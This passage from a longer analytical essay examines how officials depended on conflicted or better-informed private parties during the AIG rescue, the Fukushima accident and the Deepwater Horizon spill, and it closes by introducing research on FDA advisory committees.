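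New York Fed officials told the GAO that they had phoned eight of the 16 counterparties on 5 and 6 November and given them until the evening of 7 November to make an offer. Their script included a request for "a compelling offer", but also a statement that taking part was entirely voluntary. UBS said it would accept 2% less if all the others did the same. None of the other seven offered anything. On 7 November the staff recommended that Geithner stop negotiating and pay in full. They told Barofsky's office that he "acquiesced". When asked whether he had given them their "marching orders" to do so, one of them said "yes, absolutely".

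The banks remembered a less determined effort to win discounts than the officials did. The GAO interviewed 14 of the 16 counterparties, and their accounts suggested that the New York Fed had asked only five for a discount, then dropped the request. Two said its officials had implied that they might lose access to emergency lending if they refused, but the officials denied this. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since the officials wanted to look diligent and the banks wanted to look as if they had no choice but to take the money. Neither side disputes that the negotiation lasted about three days.

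AIG had already been trying to settle with the banks itself, according to House Oversight Committee staff. A company near bankruptcy can credibly warn its creditors that they may get less if they hold out. Once the government had shown that it would not let AIG fail, the banks had little reason to believe such a warning.

New York Fed officials gave Barofsky's office several reasons for not pressing harder:

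- They had decided to treat all the counterparties alike, foreign banks as well as American ones.
- They were acting for AIG, so they would not use their power as supervisors of some of the banks.
- The contracts entitled the banks to full payment, and the officials were uncomfortable interfering with them.
- They thought it unethical to threaten an AIG bankruptcy that they had no intention of allowing.
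- If they forced discounts on the banks, rating agencies might conclude that the Fed was backing away from AIG, and downgrade it.

Barofsky called these concerns valid, but found that together they produced a strategy that Geithner admitted had little chance of success. Equal treatment caused the most trouble. Every bank had to accept the same terms, so any one of them could block a discount for all. It also ignored large differences between the banks. American banks, unlike French ones, had just received billions from TARP. Goldman's CDOs were worth about 40 cents on the dollar and UBS's about 66, so full payment arguably did much more for Goldman.

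The French banks were the hardest obstacle. Risk.net's *Sigtarp report criticises New York Fed* reported that the law prevented Société Générale and Calyon from agreeing to voluntary discounts. After Barofsky published his audit, French regulators told his office that they had not refused further talks and that an exception might have been possible, though it would probably have required high-level negotiations and the agreement of every counterparty. The payments had become a scandal by then, which gave the French a reason to sound flexible. Even so, no senior American official appears to have tested their position. According to Barofsky, Geithner, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and the banks' chief executives did not take part in the talks. New York Fed officials gave the GAO a slightly different account, saying that most of the first calls went to chief executives or other senior managers.

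Only a few weeks earlier, Paulson and Bernanke had called the heads of nine large financial institutions to Washington and persuaded them to accept $125 billion of TARP money. Barofsky used the episode to show that officials knew how to apply pressure, but said it was impossible to know whether pressure would have worked in November. I think the comparison is limited, because persuading a bank to accept cheap capital is much easier than persuading it to give up money it is owed under a contract.

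Darrell Issa, then the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, called the payments a "backdoor bailout" in the committee's *SIGTARP Report Confirms Back-Door Bailout for Counterparties* (2009). Geithner denied that helping the banks had been a consideration. Barofsky did not settle the question of intent, but he said the design of the rescue sent tens of billions of dollars to the counterparties whatever its purpose. Most of that transfer followed from the September decision to rescue AIG. Even in the adviser's boldest scenario, the November negotiation could have recovered only about a tenth of the total. That is still a great deal of public money, but the argument over the discount has probably received more attention than its size deserves.

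Rating agencies had no formal seat in the rescue of AIG but still influenced its terms. They told the New York Fed that they would be concerned if AIG had no share in Maiden Lane III's eventual profits, since that could leave the company weaker. Partly for this reason, officials gave AIG a third of those profits, which an adviser estimated at $15.7 billion. Bond issuers paid the agencies for their ratings, and the agencies had overrated many of the mortgage securities behind the crisis. Officials still had to satisfy them because a downgrade would have triggered the cash demands that the rescue was meant to stop.

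At first the Fed refused to name the counterparties, warning that disclosure could destabilise AIG and the markets. AIG published the list in March 2009 after pressure from Congress. Barofsky found no sign that the disclosure had harmed the company or the markets. But his evidence covers only publication four months after the deal, so it does not show that publication in November 2008 would have been equally safe.

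### BlackRock and the other hired experts

Officials also hired outside firms for their expertise. From 2008 to 2010 the Reserve Banks, mainly the New York Fed, awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million to run their emergency programmes. GAO auditors found that the Reserve Banks had awarded about two-thirds of the contracts, accounting for 79% of the fees, without competition. BlackRock, an asset manager, received $181.8 million for managing the three Maiden Lane companies, the first of which had taken over assets from the failed investment bank Bear Stearns. Its work included valuing the assets, selling them and negotiating with counterparties.

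The New York Fed chose BlackRock for the two AIG companies because BlackRock had already evaluated the assets for AIG, which saved weeks. But this meant the public lender was relying on a firm that had formed its opinion while working for the borrower and would have to admit its own mistakes to correct them.

BlackRock also had conflicts of interest because it managed similar securities for other clients, who could gain or lose from what the New York Fed bought or sold. The protections in the New York Fed's contracts for such work included separate teams, sometimes on different floors with electronic locks, monitoring of emails for improper sharing of information, and limits on staff trading. BlackRock's shareholders were another source of conflict. The Richmond Fed ruled the firm out as an adviser on support for Bank of America, which owned a large stake in it. Bank of America had acquired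 the stake by buying Merrill Lynch. In November 2008 Merrill still owned the stake and was also one of the AIG counterparties that Maiden Lane III was paying.

I know of no evidence that the shareholding affected BlackRock's work, and the damage it could do was limited because the banks received full value in total whatever price Maiden Lane III put on the CDOs. A slanted valuation would mainly have moved money between Maiden Lane III and AIG. But only one of the two Reserve Banks thought the shareholding disqualified BlackRock.

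The need for speed justified some of the contracts awarded without competition. The New York Fed picked the asset manager PIMCO one day after announcing a programme to buy companies' short-term debt, and PIMCO began work three weeks before it had signed a final contract. But speed does not explain how long such contracts lasted. Federal agencies must generally limit emergency contracts without competition to a year, a rule that did not bind the Reserve Banks. The largest that the New York Fed awarded this way lasted more than two years, and some could have run for ten. It could also run competitions quickly, and chose investment managers for its purchases of mortgage securities in as little as four weeks.

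In December 2008 the GAO told the Treasury to create a comprehensive system for policing its TARP contractors' conflicts of interest, which it had lacked. The Treasury's interim rules, issued in January 2009, required a contractor to supply a written plan for managing its conflicts, certify that the information was complete and accurate, report new conflicts and renew the certification periodically. The New York Fed mostly accepted firms' existing company-wide policies instead. When it wrote to 13 contractors in December 2008 to ask about conflicts, five replied, and only a few of those enclosed a detailed plan.

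One of the five firms, which held securities for several programmes, declared that it knew of no potential conflicts. That month an affiliate began borrowing from one of those programmes. The New York Fed's ethics officer found out two years later, when the Fed published the names of borrowers. Officials considered the risk low because the firm's work was mostly administrative and it had barriers to keep information from the affiliate. The case still shows that a declaration is of little use unless someone checks it against a list of who is receiving money. On-site inspections could have caught more, but the New York Fed did some of them 12 to 14 months into a contract, when the programmes were winding down.

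The New York Fed's own staff had conflicts too. Its code of conduct barred them from owning shares in banks, but not in insurers such as AIG, because nobody had expected it to rescue one. On 19 September 2008, three days after the AIG loan, Geithner granted a waiver to a senior official who owned shares in AIG and General Electric and was advising on both. The ethics officer's main reasons were that the official's work was critical, that the shares made up less than 5% of the official's holdings, and that selling them might break securities law because the official now had inside information. The last reason matters for any emergency body that relies on divestment, because experts who have learned the government's plans may no longer be able to sell legally.

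Commercial banks elect most Reserve Bank directors. The GAO identified at least 18 current and former directors with ties to institutions that had used an emergency programme, according to POGO's *GAO Raises Serious Concerns about Conflicts of Interest and Inadequate Transparency*. Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York Fed's board, was also a director and shareholder of Goldman. After Goldman became a bank holding company in September 2008, the rules barred him from holding its shares. The New York Fed asked for a waiver, and he bought more shares while the request was pending. He resigned in May 2009, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the purchases.

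The GAO concluded that directors had not directly taken part in authorising emergency loans or setting their terms. This is hard to reconcile with Barofsky's account, in which the New York Fed's directors approved the decision to pay AIG's counterparties in full. The directors may only have endorsed what the staff had already decided, but a board with such ties was a poor final check on that payment.

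The auditors found no case in which a contractor's conflict of interest had compromised the Fed's policy goals. This is only partly reassuring, because an investigator can establish that a contractor traded on secret information but will struggle to prove that another firm would have valued a portfolio differently, particularly three years later and without a rival valuation from the time.

### What investors thought Geithner's contacts were worth

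*The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, a 2016 economic study by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Amir Kermani, James Kwak and Todd Mitton, offers a more indirect measure of how much contact with officials mattered. It examines share prices around 21 November 2008, when news broke late on a Friday that President-elect Obama would nominate Geithner as Treasury secretary. If investors expected firms with connections to Geithner to do better with him in office, those firms' shares should have risen more than others'.

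The study measured firms' connections to Geithner in three ways: meetings between him and their executives in 2007 and 2008, recorded in his official diary; executives' service with him on the boards of non-profits; and headquarters in New York City. For each firm, it calculated the abnormal return, the gap between the actual return on its shares and the return predicted from their usual relationship to the market. It then compared the abnormal returns of connected financial firms with those of other financial firms.

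Connected firms gained about 6% more after the first full day of trading and about 12% more after ten trading days. A 12% gain is about $1.2 billion for a firm worth $10 billion. In January 2009, when reports of Geithner's unpaid taxes threatened his confirmation, connected firms' shares did unusually badly. That fall matters because the government announced a rescue of Citigroup over the November weekend, which could have lifted large New York banks whoever was going to the Treasury. The rescue cannot easily explain why connected firms' shares fell when Geithner was in trouble.

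In their reading, investors expected that a Treasury secretary who had to make large decisions quickly would rely on a small network of financiers he already knew. Investors could expect this without thinking him corrupt. But share prices reflect what investors believed, so the study cannot show that connected firms received better treatment. Investors may also have thought that Geithner's general preference for supporting large banks would help the sort of firms he happened to know. Johnson and Kwak had been prominent critics of the rescues before they worked on the study, but others can check the result against public share prices.

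Geithner had never worked for a bank. He had made these contacts largely through his job at the New York Fed, which included meeting bank executives. He would therefore have had almost nothing to declare under rules on shareholdings, former employers and gifts.

### What the evidence can decide

Critics of the rescues made several different charges. Buiter's August 2008 warning about officials absorbing the banks' outlook concerned the Fed's earlier conduct, so it cannot be evidence about AIG. Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, went further in "The Quiet Coup", a 2009 article for the *Atlantic*. He argued that the financial industry had effectively captured the US government, and that officials were protecting insolvent banks when they should have forced them to restructure. Kwak quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who made the milder argument that people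 who spend their time with bankers "come to think that what's good for Wall Street is good for America".

Officials replied that they had no time and no one else with the expertise, that they had good reason to fear a wider collapse, and that the public got its money back. The Federal Reserve (2010) said that it and the Treasury had acted to protect households and businesses while doing everything possible to protect taxpayers. To its credit, it also said it would welcome a full GAO review, although Congress would probably have asked for one anyway.

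Lack of time is a good defence of the AIG loan but a weak defence of what came later. Geithner said the Fed first received non-public information about AIG's potentially fatal shortage of cash on 12 September, four days before the loan. Another agency supervised AIG, and New York Fed staff were busy watching four large investment banks. But signs of trouble had appeared a year earlier, and the New York Fed had no fallback if private lenders refused. By November it had had eight weeks, twice as long as it took to run its fastest competition for investment managers. In that time it could have asked a second firm to value the CDOs, or sent senior officials to Paris. Fear of another downgrade did create urgency, but it does not explain why officials allowed only about three days to negotiate discounts.

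The GAO's findings support officials who said they could not value the assets themselves, but they do not show that only firms with a stake in the outcome could, or that such firms had to be close to the decision. Hennessey and Lazear describe another way to reduce the government's dependence on valuations. Until October, officials judged each failing firm separately, working out what it was worth and whether its collapse would bring others down. TARP let them offer capital to many banks at once. Some of those banks did not need the money, but officials no longer had to be right about every one.

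No evidence can settle whether AIG's bankruptcy would have caused a wider collapse. The GAO found only one quantitative analysis of the danger AIG posed. It was based on the past behavior of AIG's share price and concluded that the company was not systemically important. Officials said they had done the analysis before Lehman failed and that it did not account for the panic afterwards. They relied mostly on judgment, which was reasonable in the circumstances but hard for anyone else to check. Hennessey and Lazear, former officials defending their own side's record, offer some support for that judgment. They think most of the failures shared a cause, falling asset values, so saving one firm would have done little for the others. They make an exception for AIG because it had sold so much protection to other companies.

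Even if the rescue was necessary, its terms may have been wrong. An official could believe that AIG had to survive and still think its counterparties should accept 98 cents on the dollar.

Repayment is the easiest claim to check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*, aid to the company peaked at $141.8 billion in April 2009 and ended in 2013, after AIG had repaid all of the Fed's loans. In January 2010 Barofsky cited the Treasury's projection that it would lose more than $30 billion on its AIG investments, but that loss did not occur. The Treasury also made an overall profit on its investments in banks. Britain did less well. It put £45.5 billion into RBS and had lost about £10 billion when it sold its last shares in 2025, although it recovered slightly more than it paid for its stake in Lloyds.

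But repayment does not prove that the price was fair when officials agreed to it. A lender can charge a shaky business too little interest for the risk and still be repaid in full. In February 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to monitor TARP, estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for bank shares and other assets worth about $176 billion at the time. Part of that gap was deliberate, since the aim was to strengthen the banks, but it was still a transfer to their shareholders and creditors. The later profits came from a recovery that nobody could count on in October 2008.

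Of the charges against the officials, the evidence is least conclusive on capture. No investigator has shown that Paulson, Geithner or their staff set out to enrich the banks, and each of the New York Fed's reasons for paying in full is reasonable on its own. The critics' best evidence is that all these reasons favoured the banks. Officials treated the banks' contracts as untouchable and any concessions as voluntary, yet they took nearly 80% of AIG from its shareholders. A defender could reply that AIG had asked for help and could refuse the terms, whereas the counterparties had asked for nothing and held valid contracts. That is a fair legal answer, but it doesn't show whether officials had absorbed the banks' view of contracts. The Fed did not fully document the basis for its decisions, so investigators had to reconstruct the officials' reasoning from interviews they gave after the payments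 had become controversial.

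## Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon: when the operator holds the knowledge

The New York Fed could have hired a second firm to value AIG's assets, but after an industrial accident there may be no alternative, because the company at fault owns the site, the instruments and the repair equipment, and employs most of the people who know how they work. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was in that position at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, as was the oil company BP after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The Japanese and US governments at first relied on what the companies told them, and later insisted on being present when the companies made decisions.

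### Kan's advisers at Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March left Fukushima Daiichi with almost no electric power, so its control rooms lost most of the gauges that showed the state of the fuel in the three overheating reactors. Japanese law put the prime minister, Naoto Kan, in charge of the response. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated nuclear plants, was supposed to keep him informed, and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a panel of experts, to advise him.

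NISA could tell Prime Minister Naoto Kan little, because it got its information from TEPCO's head office, which was struggling to find out what was happening at the plant. NISA's own inspectors left the site early on 12 March. Its director-general, Nobuaki Terasaka, had studied economics and could not answer Kan's technical questions. Haruki Madarame, the nuclear engineer who chaired the Safety Commission, understood reactors but had almost no data on these ones. On the morning of 12 March he told Kan that there would be no hydrogen explosion, because the vessel enclosing the reactor contained nitrogen instead of air. He was right about the vessel, but hydrogen had leaked into the building around it, and the building exploded that afternoon.

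TEPCO had sent Ichiro Takekuro, a former head of its nuclear division, to the prime minister's office as a liaison. In principle he was there to supply information, but he often could not explain what was happening at the plant. Workers were slow to vent steam from reactor 1 because they had no power and had to open valves by hand in dangerous radiation. Ministers suspected the company of stalling, and the industry minister formally ordered it to go ahead. Prime Minister Naoto Kan flew to the plant that morning to question its manager, Masao Yoshida, in person.

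On the evening of 12 March, Yoshida's crew began pumping seawater into reactor 1 to cool it. In Tokyo, Kan was still asking his advisers whether the water might restart the chain reaction, and Madarame had said the chance was not zero. Takekuro telephoned Yoshida, learned that the pumping had begun, and told him to stop because the prime minister's office had not yet approved it. TEPCO's head office backed Takekuro. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to ignore the order he was about to give, then loudly ordered a stop over the video link to Tokyo. The pumping continued, but TEPCO said publicly that it had paused for nearly an hour and did not correct this until late May.

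Takekuro guessed what the politicians wanted and passed his guess to the plant as an instruction, much as SAGE's modellers later guessed which policies ministers would accept. That guess is enough to explain the call, though TEPCO also had a commercial reason to hesitate, since seawater would permanently ruin the reactor. A liaison who only carried facts would have told Kan that the pumps were already running. If Yoshida had obeyed, the reactor would have lost its cooling water because of a question that nobody in Tokyo had meant as an order.

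Early on 15 March ministers woke Kan to tell him that TEPCO wanted to withdraw its staff from the plant. He summoned the company's president, then drove to its head office at about half past five, told the executives that withdrawal was out of the question, and set up a joint headquarters there. The industry minister and Kan's aide Goshi Hosono worked from the building, where they found a video link to the plant that TEPCO had been using since the first day and the prime minister's office had never had.

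From then on officials heard about problems at the same time as TEPCO's managers, and could arrange help such as army or fire service water trucks on the spot. The joint headquarters came too late to save the reactors, though, because the fuel in all three had already melted. The inquiries disagree about the night that led to its creation. The parliamentary investigation found no proof that TEPCO had decided to abandon the plant entirely, while a private inquiry thought Kan's refusal had mattered. The parliamentary investigators also criticised his office for telephoning the plant directly, because the calls took up the time of people fighting the accident and confused the chain of command.

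### How NISA came to depend on the firms it regulated

Parliament had set up that investigation separately from the government's own. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* lists its ten members, among them two scientists, two lawyers, two doctors and a diplomat, and reports 900 hours of hearings. The members concluded that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO before the accident was "regulatory capture". beSpacific's *Report* reprints their finding that the disaster was "manmade", the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The members blamed the system rather than the competence of any individual.

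Regulators' dependence on the operators for information played a large part in this. According to the summary in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, regulators told nuclear operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all electric power, then asked them to write the justification. The regulators and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching site level could cut off all power at the plant. The regulator NISA belonged to the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear energy, and had fewer specialists than the companies it inspected.

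The charge of capture fits Carpenter and Moss's strict test better than most such charges made after 2008. Planning for a blackout was plainly in the public interest, the rules moved away from it, and the industry drafted the reasons for the change. But capture before the accident does not by itself explain why Kan's advisers could not help him during it. An incorruptible NISA with no information about conditions at the plant would have been almost as useless to him on 12 March. Years of deferring to TEPCO had also left the agency without its own expertise or any habit of demanding data.

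### Watching BP

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010 while finishing the Macondo well, in water about 5,000 feet deep, killing eleven workers. The blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well, and oil escaped for 87 days. The best account of who made the decisions is *Stopping the Spill*, a 2010 draft by the staff of President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. It relies heavily on confidential interviews, so readers often cannot tell which official made a claim, but it covers BP's views as well as the government's.

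The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, had at most four or five people at BP's Houston offices. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. MMS staff checked BP's procedures for safety and a Coast Guard admiral gave final approval, so the government signed off on every operation on the well. But MMS did not suggest alternatives or judge whether a plan was likely to work, and one employee said the industry had ten times MMS's expertise. Senior officials asked two other employees what they would do if the government took over, and both said they would hire a major oil company.

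BP responded actively and spent freely. Contractors recalled that when a team needed a part and could not get ahead of other customers at a machine shop, BP bought the shop. It also called in competitors such as Exxon and Shell.

But the government had no way to test BP's forecasts. In early May the company lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak to funnel oil up to a ship. BP told the Interior Department that the dome's chance of success was "Medium/High". Doug Suttles, a senior BP executive, later said that BP's engineers had put the chance at 50% at best, and outside experts told the commission's staff that the industry widely expected it to fail. Gas from the well combined with cold seawater to form an icy slush, which blocked the dome and made it float upwards. No official had examined BP's plan for preventing this.

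### How much oil was escaping

The government had no reliable figure for the flow of oil, though the design of almost every later operation depended on it. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, another draft by the staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces the estimates. The first official figure, up to 1,000 barrels a day, seems to have come from BP without any supporting documents. The next, 5,000, came from a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), who warned colleagues in an unsolicited one-page note that 1,000 was far too low.

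He assumed that the broken pipe was 40 centimetres wide, that oil and gas were leaving it at 15 centimetres a second, and that half of this flow was oil, which gives about 5,100 barrels a day. But he wrote that the speed could be as high as 30 centimetres a second, which would double the answer, and he left out a second leak at a kink in the pipe. He called it a very rough estimate, yet it remained the official figure for a month.

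| Date in 2010 | Who made the estimate | Barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | up to 1,000 |
| 27 April | John Amos of SkyTruth, from satellite images | 5,000–20,000 |
| 28 April | Government, from the NOAA scientist's note | 5,000 |
| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, Florida State University | 26,500 |
| 4 May | BP, worst case, in a briefing to Congress | 60,000 |
| 19 May | Steven Wereley, Purdue University, from video | about 50,000 |
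| 27 May | Government's Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000–25,000 |
| 10 June | The same group | 20,000–40,000 |
| 15 June | The same group with the energy secretary's team | 35,000–60,000 |
| 2 August | Government, after the well was closed | 62,000, falling to 53,000 |

Outside scientists estimated the flow more accurately once they had something to measure. On 12 May BP released 30 seconds of video of oil leaving the pipe, and within a day at least three of them had produced estimates several times the official one. Wereley's method tracked billows in the plume from frame to frame. BP replied that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. It had already cancelled a Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution project to measure it, saying that it needed to concentrate on the dome. Woods Hole eventually took sonar and acoustic readings on 31 May, which implied a flow of 59,200 barrels a day.

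BP had a reason to prefer a low estimate of the flow rate, because American law sets the maximum fine for an oil spill by the barrel. An internal BP document put the expected range at 5,000 to 40,000 barrels a day. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over the flow rate, though a jury later acquitted the executive charged with lying to investigators about it.

But the government shares the blame with BP. Within days, responders knew of worst-case figures above 60,000 barrels a day. They said they planned for these figures but did not publish them. The commission's staff were told that the White House budget office had refused NOAA permission to release its worst-case models. The Flow Rate Technical Group, which the government set up on 19 May, included Wereley and other outsiders. Oil & Gas Journal's *Scientists estimate higher flow rate in gulf spill* (2010) reported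 that BP was not a member but gave the group information. Even so, the range of up to 25,000 that the group published in May consisted only of its members' minimum estimates and left out several maximum estimates above 50,000.

The total flow is still disputed. The Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) kept the government's figure of about 4.9 million barrels, and *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012) reached about 5 million. BP argued that the government's total was 20 to 50% too high, and in 2015 a federal judge put the total at 4 million. Even the judge's figure implies an average of nearly 50,000 barrels a day, about ten times the official estimate for most of May.

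### Chu's team and the top kill

On 10 May Obama told Steven Chu, the energy secretary and a Nobel prize-winning physicist, to form a team to work with BP. Two days later Chu was in Houston with several scientists, including Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and later worked on the Kuwaiti oil fires; George Cooper, a petroleum engineer from Berkeley; and Alexander Slocum, an MIT engineer with some experience of drilling design. Engineers from three national laboratories, which mostly work on nuclear weapons, were already there. Garwin (2010), in *Science (and Technology) to Tame a Wild Deep-sea Oil Well*, described the task as providing scientific support for the government's direction of BP.

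At first Chu and the scientists directed very little. Chu had no formal place in the response's chain of command. MMS and the Coast Guard worked on the third floor of BP's headquarters and the laboratory engineers on the eighteenth, and one MMS employee never met the engineers. BP answered requests for data but seldom volunteered any, so officials had to know what to ask for. The scientists also had to learn deepwater engineering, which took most of May.

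Meanwhile BP prepared a "top kill", in which engineers would pump heavy drilling mud into the top of the well faster than the well could expel it, until the weight of the mud forced the oil back down. Success depended on how fast the oil was flowing. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, recalled that the method was unlikely to work above 15,000 barrels a day, while the national laboratories had used the official estimate of 5,000 in their calculations. On the day the operation began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was 13,000. The official replied that a new government estimate was about to put the minimum flow at 12,000 to 25,000, and the operation went ahead. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, had publicly put the odds of success at 60 to 70%, but Scientific American's *How Science Stopped BP's Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill* reports that Chu was unconvinced, and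 one of BP's contractors privately called the chance "tiny".

BP tried to stop the flow on 26, 27 and 28 May and failed each time, though it pumped at up to 80 barrels a minute on the last attempt. Its engineers spent the night of 28 May working out why, partly behind closed doors. Lars Herbst, a regional director of MMS, and the Coast Guard's Admiral Kevin Cook walked into one of the meetings and said they had a right to be there. This surprised BP's staff, since officials had apparently not insisted before. The commission's staff treat this as a turning point.

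BP's explanation was that the blowout might have broken the well's rupture disks, weak spots built into one of its steel linings to relieve pressure, and that the mud had escaped through them into the rock. If so, closing the well from above might drive oil out through the same holes and up through the seabed, where nobody could contain it. BP had planned to fit a second blowout preventer if the top kill failed, but it and the government now decided to collect the oil instead of closing the well.

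The laboratories calculated that only a fraction of the mud could have escaped through the disks, but officials still accepted the theory as plausible. Several government scientists later thought it more likely that the flow was far too strong for the mud. The low flow estimate may therefore have encouraged an attempt that was likely to fail, then made the failure look like evidence of a broken well.

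Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about the industry, makes the opposite complaint, that Chu stopped the top kill over the objections of BP's engineers and that continuing it would probably have ended the spill 48 days earlier. The blog draws on *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts* (Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne, 2011), which petroleum engineers at Louisiana State University wrote for the commission's staff. The well proved sound in July, which supports the claim that officials worried too much about the disks. But BP executives and members of Chu's team told the commission's staff that both sides had agreed to stop, and the 48-day claim assumes that a fourth attempt would have worked after three had failed.

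### From review to direction

After the top kill, BP had to present its plans to Chu's advisers and the laboratory engineers, who pressed it to prepare for worst cases. One senior official described BP's earlier attitude as "hope for the best, plan for the best, expect the best". On 19 June the Coast Guard formally required BP to submit each pending decision on containment for review, with drawings and a description of the equipment's limits. On 8 July Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, told BP it needed his personal approval at key points.

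Tooms thought the new arrangement slowed the work. He told the commission's staff that theoretical scientists think about risk differently from engineers, and that BP knew how to manage it. Government scientists found this hard to accept from a company whose well had just blown out. But some of the laboratory engineers had a similar complaint about Chu's advisers, most of whom took part by telephone. Showing that the advisers' less practical ideas would not work took time and strained relations with BP's engineers.

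The engineers' main example was a pressure gauge. Chu's advisers wanted readings from the "top hat", a loose cap that BP had placed over the leak in early June to collect oil. The first gauge failed, and the second occupied a remotely operated vehicle for several days. On 15 June lightning stopped the collection ship, which should have raised the pressure sharply, but the gauge hardly moved. Officials concluded that it had probably been clogged.

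The commission's two staff papers are hard to reconcile on the gauge. One treats it as a poor use of scarce equipment, while the other credits a sensor installed in the top hat on 13 June with the first accurate official estimate, about 60,000 barrels a day. The gauge may have worked for a day or two and then failed. If it never worked, Chu's team reached roughly the right answer partly by luck.

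Other suggestions clearly helped. On 12 May Garwin proposed drawing oil off through two side pipes on the blowout preventer, and from mid-June BP drew up to 10,000 barrels a day through one of them and burned it. The government also made BP fit two pressure sensors, accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch (psi), in the tight-fitting cap it was building to close the well. The only sensor on the old blowout preventer could be wrong by 400 psi.

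From June, officials also consulted BP's competitors more often. BP objected that these firms had a conflict of interest, and some officials discounted their advice for that reason. The firms rarely saw non-public data and worried about being sued if their advice went wrong. One participant remembered calls with no agenda and people talking over one another. But on 13 July, about two hours before BP was due to test the new cap by closing it, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen postponed the test for 24 hours while government scientists consulted other experts overnight. Those experts judged the risks manageable.

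### The night of 15 July

With the cap closed, pressure at the top of a sound well should climb until it balances the pressure in the reservoir below. A leak into the rock would hold it down. Government scientists calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to escape before oil reached the seabed, and set the limit for the test at 20,000. Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well*, give the rules that BP and the government agreed in advance:

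- If the pressure levelled off below 6,000 psi, BP would reopen the well within six hours.
- Above 7,500 psi, the test could run for at least 48 hours.
- Anything in between could mean either a slow leak or a reservoir that the spill had partly emptied, and BP could keep the well closed for 24 hours while scientists worked out which.

BP closed the cap on the afternoon of 15 July to test the well, and the pressure rose to about 6,600 pounds per square inch. BP argued that the reservoir was depleted and the well was sound. One government model implied a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day. Garwin, who had opposed the test, wanted to stop it at once. After an hour and a half, Chu's advisers agreed that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen the well.

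Suttles telephoned Herbst, who had not been at the meeting. Herbst looked at the data and agreed with BP that the well should stay closed overnight. Admiral Cook then reminded the senior officials that both sides had anticipated a reading in this range and had agreed to wait 24 hours. At 3,500 barrels a day, a full day's leak would have been well below the 20,000-barrel limit, so they could safely follow that agreement.

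Stephen Hickman of the US Geological Survey, who was at BP's headquarters, photographed the pressure curve with his mobile phone and sent it to his colleague Paul Hsieh in California. BP had warned by email that the results were "market sensitive" and should be shared only if strictly necessary. Overnight, Hsieh adapted a program for simulating groundwater. He modelled the reservoir as a square block, drained it at 55,000 barrels a day for 86 days, then closed the well in six steps. With no leak in the model, the simulated pressure was close to the measured 6,600.

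BP and Hsieh presented their explanations the next morning. Participants later disagreed about which had more influence, but the government kept the well closed and reviewed the decision every six hours. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that the model had not ruled out a leak. Ships therefore made 28 more seismic surveys to look for oil spreading through the rock and found none. Hsieh's revised model kept matching the pressure until engineers began filling the well with mud on 3 August.

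BP was right that night, and the independent scientists nearly caused more oil to spill into the Gulf. BP also had a stake in the decision, since every day the well stayed closed reduced its liability. Officials could not have known from BP's argument alone whether it reflected the evidence or the company's interest. Hsieh's model was only partly independent, because BP supplied the figures for the reservoir's size, permeability and oil. But the flow rate came from the government's group and the pressure from sensors that the government had insisted on, so BP's figures alone could not have produced the match.

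### What changed the balance

Both governments had legal power over the companies. Japan's industry minister could order TEPCO to vent a reactor on the first morning, and American admirals approved BP's operations from the start. The orders achieved little while officials could not tell whether a plan was sound or why a company was slow to carry it out. The American government's written demands on BP in June and July worked better because by then it had people who could judge the replies.

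Being in the building helped officials more in Tokyo than in Houston. At TEPCO, they got a live view of the plant just by entering the room with the screen. MMS had staff at BP from the first days, but they saw themselves as observers and could not attend half the meetings. They gained influence when Herbst and Cook insisted on joining the discussions in which BP decided what had gone wrong.

The evidence is clearest for access to raw data. Thirty seconds of video allowed a better flow estimate in a day than the government had managed in three weeks, and one photograph of a pressure curve was enough to build an independent model. In both cases, people with the right skills had been available but lacked data. The government's own scientists were less useful without data and needed time to learn the subject. Their judgment was also fallible, as the 15 July meeting showed.

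The United States had that time because the spill lasted 87 days. At Fukushima the damage to the reactors happened within four days, and a team assembled as slowly as Chu's would have arrived too late to affect it. The commission's staff suggested that the American government employ more petroleum engineers and agree in advance how to use industry experts. Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and replaced it with a regulator outside the industry ministry. Both governments needed the operator's crews and equipment during the accident, and officials had to persuade or order the operator's staff to do the work.

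## What studies of conflicted advisers have measured

Inquiries into a single emergency can rarely establish whether an expert's interests changed the advice. In the AIG rescue, for example, nobody can know what different advisers would have recommended. Researchers have a better chance when experts repeatedly face similar decisions and their choices are recorded, as on the advisory committees of the FDA, the US medicines regulator. A committee of about a dozen people, mostly doctors and scientists, hears evidence on a drug in public and often votes on whether the FDA should approve it. Members declare their ties to drug companies, and the transcripts show how they voted.

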